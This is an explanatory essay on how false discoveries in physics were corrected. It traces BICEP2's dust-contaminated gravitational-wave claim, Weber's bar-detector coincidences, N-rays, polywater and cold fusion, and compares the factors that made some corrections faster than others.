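In September 2014 Planck's team released its measurement of polarized dust in the clean parts of the sky. It had mapped the dust at 353 GHz, where dust dominates the polarized light, in a somewhat larger field centred on BICEP2's. To estimate the dust's brightness at 150 GHz, the team scaled the measurement down using the spectrum of dust in other parts of the sky. The result was 0.013 µK², give or take 0.004, at scales between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. This was about the size of the BICEP2 excess.

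Planck's measurement meant that the polarization fraction no longer had to be guessed, but it did not show that dust caused the excess. The uncertainty was about 30 per cent. Planck had measured a somewhat larger field, where the dust could differ from that in BICEP2's patch, and its map was noisy in that part of the sky. Planck's team said that the uncertainties were large and that a joint analysis was needed.

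Mortonson and Seljak put the new figure into their fit and found that the limit on r tightened from 0.11 to 0.09. They also calculated that, if there were no gravitational waves, perfect knowledge of the dust in the BICEP2 field could lower the limit to 0.05. A 20 per cent error in the dust measurement would raise it to 0.09, and a 30 per cent error to 0.10. Cosmologists therefore needed both teams' data to compare the actual patterns in the two sets of maps.

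### Using two frequencies to isolate dust

Cosmologists express the brightness of a map as the change in the microwave background's temperature that would produce it. In these units, real variations in the background, including the B-modes from gravitational waves and lensing, have the same size at every frequency.

Galactic dust, at about 20 degrees above absolute zero, gives off about 16 times as much light at 353 GHz as at 150 GHz. But a given change in the temperature of the microwave background produces about a quarter less light at 353 GHz than at 150 GHz. When dust's brightness is expressed as the equivalent change in the background's temperature, it is therefore about 22 times as bright at 353 GHz as at 150 GHz (16.4 divided by 0.74, using more exact values). Detectors accept a band of frequencies rather than a single one, and allowing for this raises the factor to about 25.

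Suppose the microwave background contributes a B-mode power S at 150 GHz and dust contributes D. Multiplying the maps point by point and averaging gives three different sums:

150 GHz map × itself: S + D

150 GHz map × 353 GHz map: S + 25D

353 GHz map × itself: S + 625D

The pattern of the dust is unrelated to that of the microwave background, so products of one with the other average out, as products of the noise from two different telescopes do. If BICEP2's excess was 10 units, the product of the two maps should contain an excess of 10 if the signal came entirely from gravitational waves, and 250 if it came entirely from dust.

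The same arithmetic removes the dust. Subtracting 4 per cent of the second sum from the first gives

(S + D) − 0.04 × (S + 25D) = 0.96 S

and dividing by 0.96 leaves only the microwave background. This works only if the factor of 25 is right and the dust has the same pattern at both frequencies.

The middle product is also the most useful because it combines Planck's frequency coverage with the sensitivity of the South Pole telescopes. Planck had observed the whole sky at seven frequencies, but its 143 GHz map of BICEP2's patch was about 20 times as noisy as the combined BICEP2 and Keck Array map. Planck's 353 GHz map was noisy too, so multiplying it by the much less noisy South Pole map showed the dust more clearly than multiplying it by itself, as Planck's team had done in September.

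### Two rival teams write one paper

The BICEP2 and Planck teams were competitors, but each had maps that the other needed. In the summer of 2014 they agreed to analyse their data together, and they had already started when Planck's dust measurement came out in September. The dispute over the slide had made it clear that neither team could settle the question alone. BICEP2's team would otherwise have had to wait for the full release of Planck's data while others speculated about the dust, and Planck's dust measurement was too noisy to show whether any signal remained.

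They also needed each other's knowledge of the instruments. BICEP2's processing removed some large patterns along the telescope's scanning direction because the atmosphere could cause them, so a direct comparison with Planck's maps would have compared different parts of the pattern. The teams therefore blurred Planck's maps to match BICEP2's resolution and applied the same filters, producing maps of what BICEP2 would have seen at Planck's frequencies. They then calculated the products with two separate sets of software, which agreed. The paper appeared under the names of both collaborations, with a single alphabetical list of authors from 112 institutions.

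Ade and colleagues compared maps from BICEP2 and the Keck Array's 2012 and 2013 seasons with Planck's 353 GHz map and found a strong match. The B-modes common to both were much brighter at 353 GHz, as the dust explanation predicted. A fit that allowed both dust and gravitational waves detected dust at 5.1 sigma. It gave a best value for r of 0.048 (+0.035/−0.032), with an upper limit of 0.12 at 95 per cent confidence. This was no evidence of gravitational waves, because 8 per cent of simulations with dust alone gave a preference for waves at least as strong.

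The fit put the dust at 3.3 µK² at 353 GHz and a scale of about two degrees. Dividing by 25 squared gives about 0.005 µK² at 150 GHz, less than half of Planck's September estimate of 0.013 but only about two standard errors below it. Part of the change in r since March came from the new Keck maps, which showed a weaker signal than BICEP2's at the largest scales. The teams had already checked that noise could explain the difference between the two telescopes. So dust accounted for a large part of the excess, and the rest was small enough to be chance.

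The data in this patch of sky were not good enough to measure how fast dust brightens with frequency, so the teams relied on Planck's measurements of 400 other regions. When they assumed a slower increase, the best value of r fell to 0.021, and when they assumed a faster one, r rose to 0.073. Neither value would have been a detection. Adding synchrotron radiation to the model made almost no difference.

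They also considered whether the dust pattern might differ slightly between 150 and 353 GHz. This would weaken the correlation between the maps, so the fit would count some of the dust as gravitational waves. A 10 per cent loss of correlation, more than Planck's data allowed, raised the estimate of r by 0.018 on average. Ignoring such a loss would therefore have made the analysis too favourable to gravitational waves, and correcting for it would not have supported the original claim.

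### Tighter limits, from more frequencies

The BICEP2 team's successors added frequencies that BICEP2 had lacked. The Keck Array's new receivers near 100 GHz (described as 95 GHz in later papers) observed at a frequency where the microwave background is bright relative to dust, and receivers at 220 GHz measured the dust itself. *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) lists the limits that followed.

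| Data from the South Pole | Frequencies at the South Pole (GHz) | Upper limit on r (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| BICEP2 and Keck Array to 2013 | 150 | 0.12 |
| To 2014 | 95, 150 | 0.09 |
| To 2015 | 95, 150, 220 | 0.062 |
| To 2018, with a new telescope, BICEP3 | 95, 150, 220 | 0.036 |

All four analyses also used Planck's maps. The analysis that set the limit of 0.036 had a standard error of 0.009 on r. The original claim of 0.20 is more than five times this limit, and a signal that strong would be unmistakable in today's data.

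The additional frequencies also reduced the need to rely on dust measurements from other parts of the sky. In the analysis of the data to 2018, the 220 GHz measurements were good enough for the team to estimate how fast the dust brightens with frequency in the patch where it was looking for the waves. According to *A Global Overview of Starobinsky Inflation beyond slow-roll with CMB-BAO* (Tarun, Modak and Schäfer, 2026), the team replaced its earlier assumption about this rate, based on Planck, with a wide range in which every value was treated as equally likely beforehand.

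In 2025 the collaboration made separate maps of the microwave background and the dust. The team first had to correct for the different resolution, filtering and sky coverage of each frequency (*BICEP/Keck XX*, 2025). Earlier analyses had separated the two only statistically, by comparing power at different scales. With maps, cosmologists can examine the dust's structure and search for residual contamination in particular places.

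No other telescope has yet matched the BICEP and Keck limit. A separate analysis of the 2018 data has put r below 0.032. *Constraints on Inflationary Gravitational Waves with Two Years of SPT-3G Data* (2025) used a camera on the South Pole Telescope that also observes at three frequencies, and found r below 0.25. This limit is much weaker and would not have excluded the original claim of 0.20, but it comes from detectors and an analysis separate from BICEP's.

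The Simons Observatory in Chile's Atacama Desert has several small telescopes designed for the same search. *The Simons Observatory* (2026), published in September, reports on the commissioning of its first two mid-frequency telescopes. The observatory plans three more small telescopes, including one for about 30 and 40 GHz, where synchrotron radiation is bright.

The next obstacle is lensing, which produces B-modes that are now a large part of the uncertainty in the BICEP and Keck data. Observing at more frequencies cannot remove these B-modes because they vary with frequency in the same way as the signal. But researchers can use a telescope with higher resolution to map how much the light has been bent, then calculate the B-modes that this should have created. The South Pole Telescope and BICEP teams, which observe the same part of the sky, plan to subtract these from BICEP's maps. *SPT-3G+*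 (2026), a plan for the South Pole Telescope's next camera, predicts that this will reduce the uncertainty in r from 0.009 to about 0.001 with data up to 2034. It gives a predicted uncertainty of 0.0014 for the Simons Observatory after ten years.

### Whether dust models are still too simple

With uncertainties this small, errors in the assumptions about dust matter more. Most analyses describe the dust in each direction with a single temperature and a single number for how fast it brightens with frequency, but a line of sight can pass through several clouds with different temperatures and compositions. In March 2026, Li, Yuan and colleagues argued in *Do We Have Sufficient Knowledge of the Galactic Foreground Emission* that this description fails at the frequencies where cosmologists look for gravitational waves.

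They compared the brightness of the sky at pairs of frequencies, one small area at a time. A dust model predicts the ratio of each area's brightness at two frequencies. If the model is right, a plot of the measured ratios against the predicted ones should follow a straight line at 45 degrees. The single-component models did reasonably well above 353 GHz, but between 100 and 353 GHz the points departed clearly from the line, most of all for the 100 and 143 GHz pair. The measured ratios varied more from place to place than the models predicted, so scaling high-frequency dust maps down to these frequencies gave the wrong amount of dust.

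The only available model with two kinds of dust did worse, although it should have done better. Li and colleagues blame its simplifications. There were too few frequencies to fit every quantity separately in each direction, so the model's creators had used the same values across the whole sky for several of them, including how fast each kind of dust brightens with frequency. Li and colleagues found that every simplification of this kind made the estimates worse, and concluded that future experiments need more frequency bands.

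Other analyses were more reassuring. Planck's team reported in 2017 that the pattern of polarized dust changed with frequency, which would be a sign of this complexity, but a reanalysis of the same data the following year found no convincing evidence of a change. Planck's later analysis did not detect one either, although it could not rule one out. These studies compared the strength of the patterns at different scales, while Li and colleagues worked directly on the maps. Their test may be more sensitive, but it shows that existing models of dust brightness are inaccurate, whereas the search for gravitational waves depends on polarization. Polarization could be more complicated still, because two clouds with different magnetic fields can partly cancel each other's polarization, and the balance between them changes with frequency.

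In the 2015 analysis, a 10 per cent loss of correlation between the frequencies raised r by 0.018, and the shift was proportional to the loss. A 1 per cent loss would therefore have raised r by about 0.002. That was negligible when the claim was 0.20, but it is twice the uncertainty that the South Pole teams hope to reach. Current analyses use more frequencies and would respond differently, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, dust that is more complicated than the model can again look like weak gravitational waves.

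### What the correction meant for inflation

The dust finding invalidated the claimed detection of gravitational waves but left open whether inflation happened. Different versions of inflation predict very different values of r, some far too small for any present telescope to measure. A confirmed r of 0.20 would have strongly supported the theory. Without it, cosmologists still had the earlier evidence for inflation, but one of the theory's main predictions, gravitational waves, remained untested.

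The correction changed which versions of inflation looked plausible. Inflation needs a field to drive the expansion, and in one of the simplest models the field's energy grows with the square of its strength. This model predicts an r of about 0.14, so a detection near 0.20 would have been encouraging for it. After including Planck's dust measurement, Mortonson and Seljak found that the data disfavoured the model at nearly three sigma. The present limit of 0.036 is about a quarter of the value it predicts. Tarun and colleagues note that the limit strongly disfavours simple models of this family that predict an r of about 0.05 or more.

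It leaves room for a model that the Russian physicist Alexei Starobinsky proposed in 1980, which modifies Einstein's theory of gravity. In this model r is approximately 12/N², where N measures how much the universe expanded between the moment when the variations we see today took shape and the end of inflation. N is usually between 50 and 60, which gives an r between 0.003 and 0.005. Today's telescopes cannot detect such a weak signal, but a measurement with an uncertainty of 0.001 could test the prediction.

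Other measurements already give some evidence against the model. It also predicts the spectral index, which describes how the strength of the density variations changes with scale and would be exactly 1 if they were equally strong at all scales. The prediction is between 0.960 and 0.967. The microwave background data alone give 0.968, with an uncertainty of 0.003, which is compatible with the model. Combining them with a large survey of galaxies gives about 0.973 to 0.975, which disfavours it at about two sigma. The combined value is higher because the galaxy survey and the microwave background disagree at more than three sigma about other properties of the universe. Until cosmologists understand that disagreement, the combined value is weak evidence against Starobinsky's model.

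## Slower corrections: Weber's gravitational-wave bars, N-rays, polywater and cold fusion

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, mistakenly reported gravitational waves decades before BICEP2. In June 1969 he announced that two aluminium cylinders, one in Maryland and the other near Chicago, had vibrated at the same time because gravitational waves had passed through them. Most physicists had rejected the claim by about 1975, but Weber defended it until he died in 2000.

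### Counting coincidences

A gravitational wave should make a solid cylinder vibrate by stretching and squeezing it. Weber's cylinders weighed about one and a half tonnes each and rang at about 1,660 vibrations a second. He hung them from steel wires to isolate them from the ground, and fixed crystals around their middles that produced a voltage when the metal changed shape. Heat keeps the atoms in the metal moving, so the cylinders were always ringing faintly. Their ends moved by about a tenth of the width of a proton, and the events Weber reported were about as strong as this ringing.

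A single cylinder therefore could not provide convincing evidence. Heat shakes two distant cylinders independently, but a gravitational wave would reach both at almost the same moment, so Weber looked for coincidences, moments when both signals passed a chosen threshold.

In *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments*, Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973) explained how they estimated the number of coincidences that happened by chance. Every tenth of a second, a recorder at each site wrote a number to magnetic tape showing how quickly the cylinder's energy was changing. A computer listed the moments when this number passed the threshold, about 4,000 a day for each cylinder, and counted those that appeared on both lists. It then shifted one list by 0.1 seconds and counted again, repeating this with shifts of up to 90 seconds. A wave can't ring one cylinder 30 seconds after the other, so the shifted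 lists should match only by chance, and their average count gives an estimate of the accidental coincidences.

A day contains 864,000 tenths of a second. If each cylinder passes the threshold 4,000 times a day at random, the expected number of accidental coincidences per day is

4,000 × 4,000 / 864,000 = 18.5

This comes to about 510 in 27.5 days, the length of the team's longest run. The team found an average of 538 with the lists shifted and 731 with no shift. It put the excess of 193, or seven a day, at seven standard deviations.

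Shifting the lists is a good way to measure chance coincidences. But anything else that makes the unshifted lists agree will look like a wave, including a fault in the program or a threshold that somebody chose because it gave more coincidences.

### Choosing the threshold afterwards

A high threshold excludes most of the noise but also the weaker signals, while a low one admits so many accidental coincidences that their fluctuations hide the signal. Any value in between is reasonable if the experimenter chooses it before seeing which one gives the best result.

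James Levine, a physicist at IBM, showed how choosing thresholds after seeing the data can produce a false signal. He had a computer generate two streams of random numbers, so that every coincidence between them was accidental, and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment he tried three thresholds in each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the largest excess at zero shift. Across all the segments he found 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance. The standard deviation was 42, so this was a six-sigma excess. His IBM colleague Richard Garwin described the result in a December 1974 letter, which Physics Today published with Weber's reply as *Detection of gravity waves challenged*.

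Choosing the best of nine combinations raised the excess in each segment by only about one standard deviation, which would hardly look suspicious. But over n segments the gains add up to n standard deviations, while the random scatter grows only to √n standard deviations. The total's significance is therefore about √n, or about 6.3 for 40 segments and 12.6 for 160. As with any systematic error, more data would make the false signal look more certain.

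Garwin called this an extreme example and did not prove that Weber's group had done it. He pointed out that the group published the periods in which it found an excess but not the others. He also quoted Weber as telling a conference in June 1974 that when the group found no excess, "we try harder". Weber replied that Garwin had misreported his remarks, and that he himself neither wrote the programs nor processed the tapes.

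The 1973 paper gives some support to Garwin's suspicion. Weber and colleagues wrote that they had not seen coincidences on every tape, or with every "apparently reasonable" computer program, and they blamed extra noise in each case. They explained one case convincingly, saying that a change in how they stored the signals had added noise for about a month. But a group that treats missing coincidences as a sign of a bad program will tend to keep the programs that find coincidences. According to APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, Weber never defined his threshold consistently or precisely. Levine (2004), in *Early Gravity-Wave Detection Experiments, 1960-1975*, concluded that the events were artifacts of "extremely hands-on" data analysis.

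### What Weber claimed

Weber published his claim in *Evidence for Discovery of Gravitational Radiation* on 16 June 1969. *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational* (Physics Today, 1969) reported 17 significant coincidences in three months. Weber calculated that chance would produce some of them only once in hundreds or thousands of years. In *Gravitational waves*, a March 1973 review of the field, Logan noted a very serious error in Weber's statistics, but added that a correct analysis still left more coincidences than chance would explain.

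In 1970 Weber reported 311 coincidences in seven months, and said they were most frequent when the cylinders were best placed to detect waves from the centre of our galaxy. This persuaded several groups to build detectors. Gravitational waves pass through the Earth almost unhindered, so a source at the galactic centre should produce two peaks a day, 12 hours apart, when it is overhead and when it is underfoot. Weber's 1970 data had both peaks. His data from an overlapping period had a peak at one of these times and a minimum at the other. He later combined the two halves of the day in his plots, so readers could no longer compare them.

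Theorists objected that a source at the galactic centre radiating equally in all directions would have to convert about 1,000 solar masses into gravitational waves every year. Three astrophysicists calculated that a steady loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have visible effects on the galaxy, which nobody saw. Like the argument that OPERA's neutrinos should have lost their energy, this objection made the claim implausible without showing where the mistake was. It also did not rule out a source that was nearby, short-lived or beamed towards the Earth.

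### The other detectors

By early 1973 more than a dozen groups had joined the search. Five of them obtained these results.

| Group | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, New York | One cylinder of 120 kg, later one of 480 kg | No signals in 18 days in 1973, and one unexplained pulse in 27 days that December |
| Bell Labs, New Jersey | One cylinder of 3.6 tonnes, tuned to 710 vibrations a second | No signals in three months |
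| Moscow State University | Two cylinders similar to Weber's | About 30 near-coincidences in 20 days, which the group rejected because the pulses had different shapes |
| Glasgow | Two detectors, each a third of the mass of Weber's | No correlation in six months, and one unusual joint event |
| Munich and Frascati | Two cylinders almost identical to Weber's | No sign of a common influence |

Physics Today reported the early results in October 1973 under the headline *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments*. Weber objected that nobody had repeated his experiment with equally good equipment. He had said in January 1973 that the other groups used smaller detectors, noisier instruments or different data processing. He later pointed out that IBM's first cylinder had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector, and said that IBM's two detectors were apparently the least sensitive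 of the nine in operation.

Some of this was fair at first. But three groups had independently calculated from Weber's published figures that his detectors were at least ten times less sensitive than he thought. *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence Detections* (1973), the IBM group's comparison of its results with Weber's, argued that waves strong and frequent enough to explain his coincidences would have shown up in a single cylinder. The one exception it allowed was that the waves might have become rarer or weaker since 1969 and 1970. OPERA's critics did not have this difficulty, because CERN could send more neutrinos.

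The groups also processed their signals differently. A wave adds a small push to a cylinder that is already vibrating. Weber recorded changes in the cylinder's energy, but the same push can raise or lower the energy, or leave it almost unchanged, depending on when it comes in the vibration. The other groups predicted the cylinder's motion from moment to moment and subtracted the prediction from what they measured. This isolates the push however the cylinder was already vibrating.

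Levine and Garwin (1975) described how they tested their method in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*. They used an electric plate near the end of the cylinder to give it 100 pushes of known energy at random times, then ran their normal program without giving it the times. The program found 98. They had also tested the program on simulated data, and connected the recorder for several days to a signal generator instead of the cylinder. The recorder still registered a large pulse about once a day, which they knew was false because no gravitational wave could have affected the signal generator. They traced these pulses to a design flaw that swapped two channels, and fixed it.

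### A program error and a four-hour mistake

David Douglass, a physicist at the University of Rochester, obtained one of Weber's four-day tapes from June 1973 and found an error in the Maryland program, which read the data in records of 1,000 time steps. If the first cylinder passed the threshold in the first or last step of a record, the program counted a coincidence with the next time the second cylinder did so, even if that was much later. According to Garwin, this error produced nearly all the coincidences that Weber had counted as real on this tape. Douglass wrote to Weber on 14 September 1973, three days before the paper containing these data appeared.

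The size of the effect can be estimated roughly. Each cylinder passed the threshold about 4,000 times a day, and two steps in every 1,000 were affected, so the error should have created about

4,000 × 2 / 1,000 = 8

false coincidences a day. Weber and colleagues had reported about seven a day.

They had considered a similar fault, and reported in their paper that a defective recorder might write false signals at the beginning or end of a block of data, but that they had searched for such signals and found none. The actual fault was in the program that read the tapes.

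Weber's group corrected the program within a week, but Weber did not accept that the signal had disappeared. In his reply to Garwin, he said that after his group had corrected all known errors, the tape still gave eight coincidences a day, and that documents from other laboratories confirmed this. He added that two of those laboratories had made larger errors with the same tape, and that it had taken 14 months for everyone to agree. If the error had created nearly all the coincidences, the corrected program probably could not have found as many as before unless the group had also changed something else, such as the threshold.

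The second mistake involved Douglass's own detector in Rochester. In 1973 Weber told several meetings that he had found an excess of coincidences, at 2.6 standard deviations, between that detector and a cylinder in Maryland. The excess appeared when the recordings were shifted by 1.2 seconds, close to what he expected because the Rochester clock had a deliberate one-second offset and a small error. But the Maryland group had wrongly assumed that both tapes used the same time zone. One used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the matching signals were four hours and 1.2 seconds apart. Douglass disclosed this at the June 1974 MIT conference, and Weber agreed.

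Chance alone produces a 2.6 sigma excess about once in 200 tries, and Weber had not published this one. In his reply, he wrote that after correcting the clocks his group found an excess at the right time, larger than the one he had reported. If an analysis finds an excess when the tapes are four hours apart, and another when they are aligned, the analysis is probably creating both.

Levine had also noticed that Weber's excess was too narrow. It appeared in a single time step of 0.1 seconds, but Weber's electronics smoothed the signals over several tenths of a second. When Levine simulated the equipment, simultaneous pulses in both cylinders produced an excess spread over several steps. Garwin concluded that Weber's coincidences could not have come from gravitational waves.

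According to Inside Science's *The Man Who Might Have Won a Nobel Prize* (2017), Garwin told the June 1974 conference that he would not give his talk if Weber or Douglass stood up and admitted the error. Neither did, so Garwin gave it, and he and Weber almost came to blows afterwards. Douglass later said that Weber had once intended to retract the claim.

### Weber's defence after 1975

Allan Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, dates the consensus against Weber to 1975, while APS puts it in the late 1970s. In 1976 Weber answered the charge that he had tuned his threshold by publishing an analysis of nine days of data at a series of thresholds. He found an excess at all of them, between two and more than four standard deviations. The following year he described further precautions, including that he had stopped processing data himself in 1972. Franklin found only seven citations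 of these two papers between 1977 and 1981, none very positive, and no attempt to answer the threshold analysis.

Weber also suggested ways his cylinders might be more sensitive than theory allowed. In 1970 he proposed that a wave might release energy stored in the metal. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this by giving its detector pushes too weak to register, and after two months none had become detectable. In 1984 Weber claimed that other observers had confirmed all his group's results since 1980. One of his two main examples was his own joint experiment with physicists in Rome, which found a significant excess in only the first of three periods. The other was a Stanford experiment that had set only an upper limit on gravitational waves.

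The National Science Foundation, Weber's main funder, stopped supporting the work in 1987, and he continued with money he raised himself. He died in September 2000. LIGO, a pair of laser observatories in the United States, first detected gravitational waves on 14 September 2015. Trimble, Weber's widow and a co-author of the 1973 paper, notes that this was the fifteenth anniversary of his death in the Jewish calendar. The signals LIGO detects change lengths by about one part in 10²¹, roughly 100,000 times less than the smallest change Weber's cylinders could measure.

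### Did the evidence end the dispute?

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of these physicists between 1972 and 1976, and concluded that experiments alone could not have settled the question. To know whether a good detector should register gravitational waves, physicists had to know whether detectable waves reached Earth. To find that out, they needed a good detector, but they could judge a detector only by whether it gave the right answer. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It rarely matters in routine work, because a student can check a thermometer in boiling water, but in 1970 nobody had a confirmed gravitational wave with which to check a detector.

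Franklin disagreed. His reply, *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), treats Collins's view as scepticism about experimental evidence in general. Franklin argued that physicists could calibrate their detectors with a known push, cross-check each other's programs and look for errors, and that Weber lost because he did badly on all three. Collins answered that he had never called Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible. Both accept that the critics had good reasons, but they disagree about whether those reasons were enough without a prior agreement about what counted as a working detector.

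The arguments of 1972 and 1973 mostly support Collins. Each side thought the other's detector was at fault, and the null results did not settle the dispute. Logan wrote in March 1973 that a definitive comparison probably required a two-detector experiment at least as sensitive as Weber's. Weber said in 1975 that others failed because they lacked the dedication to make a difficult experiment work, according to Cardiff University's *Webquote*, which contains some of Collins's interviews. The same collection includes a 1976 letter from Rainer Weiss, an MIT physicist who later helped found LIGO. Weiss thought reviewers had turned down his first grant proposal, written about the end of 1972, partly because nobody had yet "convincingly confirmed or refuted" Weber's experiments.

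Calibration did not fully escape the circle either. Collins points out that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the electric pushes as a substitute for gravitational waves. This is true, but he would then have had to claim that aluminium responds differently to a gravitational push than to an electric one of the same energy. Others could have tested that claim, as Drever's group tested Weber's idea about stored energy. The assumption behind calibration was well supported, and more than a convention the critics shared.

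Franklin overstates his case when he writes that Weber could not detect calibration pulses with his own method. Weber and colleagues had calibrated their detectors, and reported in 1973 that they had detected such pulses. They estimated that a pulse with the same energy as the cylinder's thermal vibration would register as a coincidence 20 per cent of the time, and one with a sixtieth of that energy 1 per cent of the time. These results were weak, and the group counted a pulse as observed if the signal exceeded only twice its average, which noise alone often does.

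The errors are the best evidence for Franklin's view. Physicists did not need a working detector, or to know whether gravitational waves exist, to check whether a program matched the wrong events, whether two tapes used the same time zone, or whether random numbers could produce a six-sigma excess. The regress therefore does not apply to these checks. The errors removed the reasons for believing Weber, but physicists still needed the null results and the calibration to show that no waves were reaching the Earth.

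It is difficult to say whether the errors or the better null results counted more, because both came to light in the same two years. After 1975 the physicists again seem to have behaved more as Collins describes. They ignored the 1976 threshold analysis because they no longer trusted Weber, although nobody had found a mistake in it. That was a reasonable use of their time after the errors of 1973 and 1974, but they were judging Weber more than his new data. Philosophers are still arguing about calibration, and *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) returned to the dispute with a much larger instrument in mind.

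### Three other false discoveries

René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, announced N-rays in the spring of 1903. He detected them by watching for a slight brightening of a faint light in a dark room. In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and secretly removed an essential prism from the experiment, but the observers kept reporting the same results. Wood published his account in *Nature* on 29 September, and most physicists outside France then dropped the subject. A few French colleagues continued to defend the claim for another year or two. In 1906 Blondlot declined a French journal's proposal for a controlled test, and he apparently maintained the claim until his death in 1930.

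Polywater was supposed to be a dense, syrupy kind of water that formed in very thin glass tubes. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin reported it in 1962, and Boris Deryagin took up the work at his larger laboratory in Moscow. It attracted wide attention in the West only in 1969. In 1970 and 1971 Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs and his colleagues showed that the samples contained impurities, and that their infrared spectrum resembled that of human sweat. Deryagin accepted in 1973 that impurities explained the effect, and after that almost no one believed in polywater.

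Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, chemists working at the University of Utah, announced cold fusion at a press conference on 23 March 1989. They said that a palladium electrode in heavy water had produced more heat than chemistry could explain, and attributed the excess to nuclear fusion. No single test was decisive, but a California Institute of Technology group reported at the start of May that it could not reproduce the effect, several other laboratories also failed, and in November a US Department of Energy panel found the evidence unconvincing. A second panel in 2004 also recommended against a dedicated federal research programme. Neither chemist withdrew the claim, and Fleischmann died in 2012. A small group of researchers still holds conferences on the subject.

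### Correction times compared

The table below compares correction times for the claimants and for the field. The field's times are rougher because a field's change of mind has no announced date. They run until most specialists had stopped treating the claim as a probable discovery. Few specialists ever treated OPERA's result that way, so its time runs to ICARUS's contrary measurement. Polywater has two starting points because most of the people who later rejected it first heard of it in 1969.

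| Claim | Announced | Main evidence against it | Correction time for the field | Correction time for the claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | September 2011 | Fibre fault and ICARUS timing, early 2012 | About 6 months | 259 days |
| BICEP2 | March 2014 | Planck's dust measurement, September 2014, and the joint analysis, January 2015 | About 6 months | 319 days |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | Failed replications, from May 1989 | 2 to 8 months | Never; Fleischmann died 23 years later |
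| N-rays | Spring 1903 | Wood's visit, September 1904 | About 18 months | Never; Blondlot died 27 years later |
| Weber's gravitational waves | June 1969 | Null results and analysis errors, 1973 to 1975 | About 6 years | Never; Weber died 31 years later |
| Polywater | 1962 | Impurities in the samples, 1970 and 1971 | About 9 years, or 2 from 1969 | About 11 years |

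## What made the two corrections fast

Most physicists gave up on cold fusion within about eight months, roughly as quickly as they gave up on BICEP2's gravitational waves, but Fleischmann and Pons never withdrew their claim. Deryagin withdrew his claim about polywater, about two years after others had shown that the samples were impure. An explanation of the fast corrections must therefore cover both how other physicists obtained evidence strong enough to reject a claim and why the claimants accepted that evidence.

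The table compares six possible explanations with the six claims. "Later" means the condition was absent when the claim first appeared but held by the time the claim failed.

| Possible explanation | OPERA | BICEP2 | Cold fusion | N-rays | Weber | Polywater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another instrument observed the same source and shared none of the suspect parts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
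| The claim was a number with a published error estimate | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Established theory made the claim improbable | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Rivals had the means and the motive to check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Later |
| The claimants helped to find the error and published the correction | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Later |
| The claimants' careers did not depend on the effect | Yes | Partly | At first | Yes | No | Yes |

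Several of these entries are judgements, and six cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. A case can still be evidence against an explanation if the proposed cause was missing from a fast correction or present in a slow one.

### A second instrument on the same source

In both fast corrections, an independent instrument observed the same source. This was the only factor fully present in both and in none of the other corrections. ICARUS detected neutrinos from the same CERN pulses as OPERA, and Planck had mapped the same patch of sky as BICEP2, so neither the OPERA nor the BICEP2 team could reply that the other instrument had looked at something different.

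Defenders of the other claims could explain away failed replications. Weber's supporters could suppose that gravitational waves had become rarer since 1970. Laboratories that tested cold fusion had to build their own cells, so its defenders could blame the palladium. When observers saw no N-rays, believers could blame the observers' eyesight. Polywater was harder to correct, because laboratories that followed the recipe used the same kind of thin glass tubes and could reproduce both the contamination and the effect, which looked like confirmation.

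Onlookers can sometimes be persuaded that a result is wrong without an independent look at the same source. The theoretical physicist Amelino-Camelia (2012) notes in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science* that repeated failures to reproduce cold fusion showed that the original experiment contained an error, even if nobody ever finds out what it was. That was enough for most physicists, but it still allowed the two chemists behind the experiment to go on believing their result.

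Separate instruments can also disagree for years. In 1985 John Simpson reported a kink in the energy spectrum of electrons from radioactive tritium, which suggested that some of the neutrinos emitted with them had a mass of about 17 keV, a thirtieth of the electron's. Some groups found nothing, while others found a similar kink in the spectrum of radioactive sulphur, one of them at eight sigma. Goodman (2019), in *Neutrino Mistakes*, credits the definitive exclusion to a 1993 experiment led by Stuart Freedman. Freedman's group mixed a little radioactive carbon into its sulphur to produce an artificial kink of known size. Its detector picked up that kink, so poor sensitivity could not explain why the group found no sign of a 17 keV neutrino. Andrew Hime, who had reported the eight-sigma signal, calculated that electrons scattering in his apparatus had probably caused it.

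That correction took eight years, although the claim was a precise number, rivals were checking it and one of the claimants helped to explain the error. Until then, there had been no test that everybody trusted to detect the effect if it was there. The IBM group ran a similar test when it pushed its cylinder 100 times and detected 98 of the pushes.

### A claim that could fail

OPERA reported how early its neutrinos arrived, so other physicists could work out how precise a test had to be. ICARUS needed only seven neutrinos to test the claim. BICEP2's critics could likewise calculate how bright the dust would have to be to explain the whole excess.

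A dispute over a vague claim can last indefinitely. In 1994 LSND, an experiment at Los Alamos, reported more electron antineutrinos than expected, possibly because of an undiscovered "sterile" neutrino that does not interact through the weak force. When Goodman wrote 25 years later, a sizeable minority of neutrino physicists still thought the evidence justified an aggressive search, though he had the impression that many of them no longer expected the simplest version of the idea to be right. He thought no experiment could settle the question, because nobody can rule out an effect that its supporters have not specified.

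OPERA's published list of errors was less useful for finding the fault. The fibre had one of the smallest uncertainties on the list, so outsiders had no reason to suspect it from the list. Amelino-Camelia counts more than 200 papers about the anomaly in six months, and says the real faults were not among those that physicists had suspected. Critics concentrated on the GPS link and on the matching of neutrinos to proton bursts. Adam and colleagues answered some of their questions in the revised paper. Heating by a burst made the hottest part of the graphite target only 0.3 per cent less dense, and shifting the pulses of the focusing magnets by 100 microseconds, about ten times the length of a burst, reduced the beam by less than 1 per cent.

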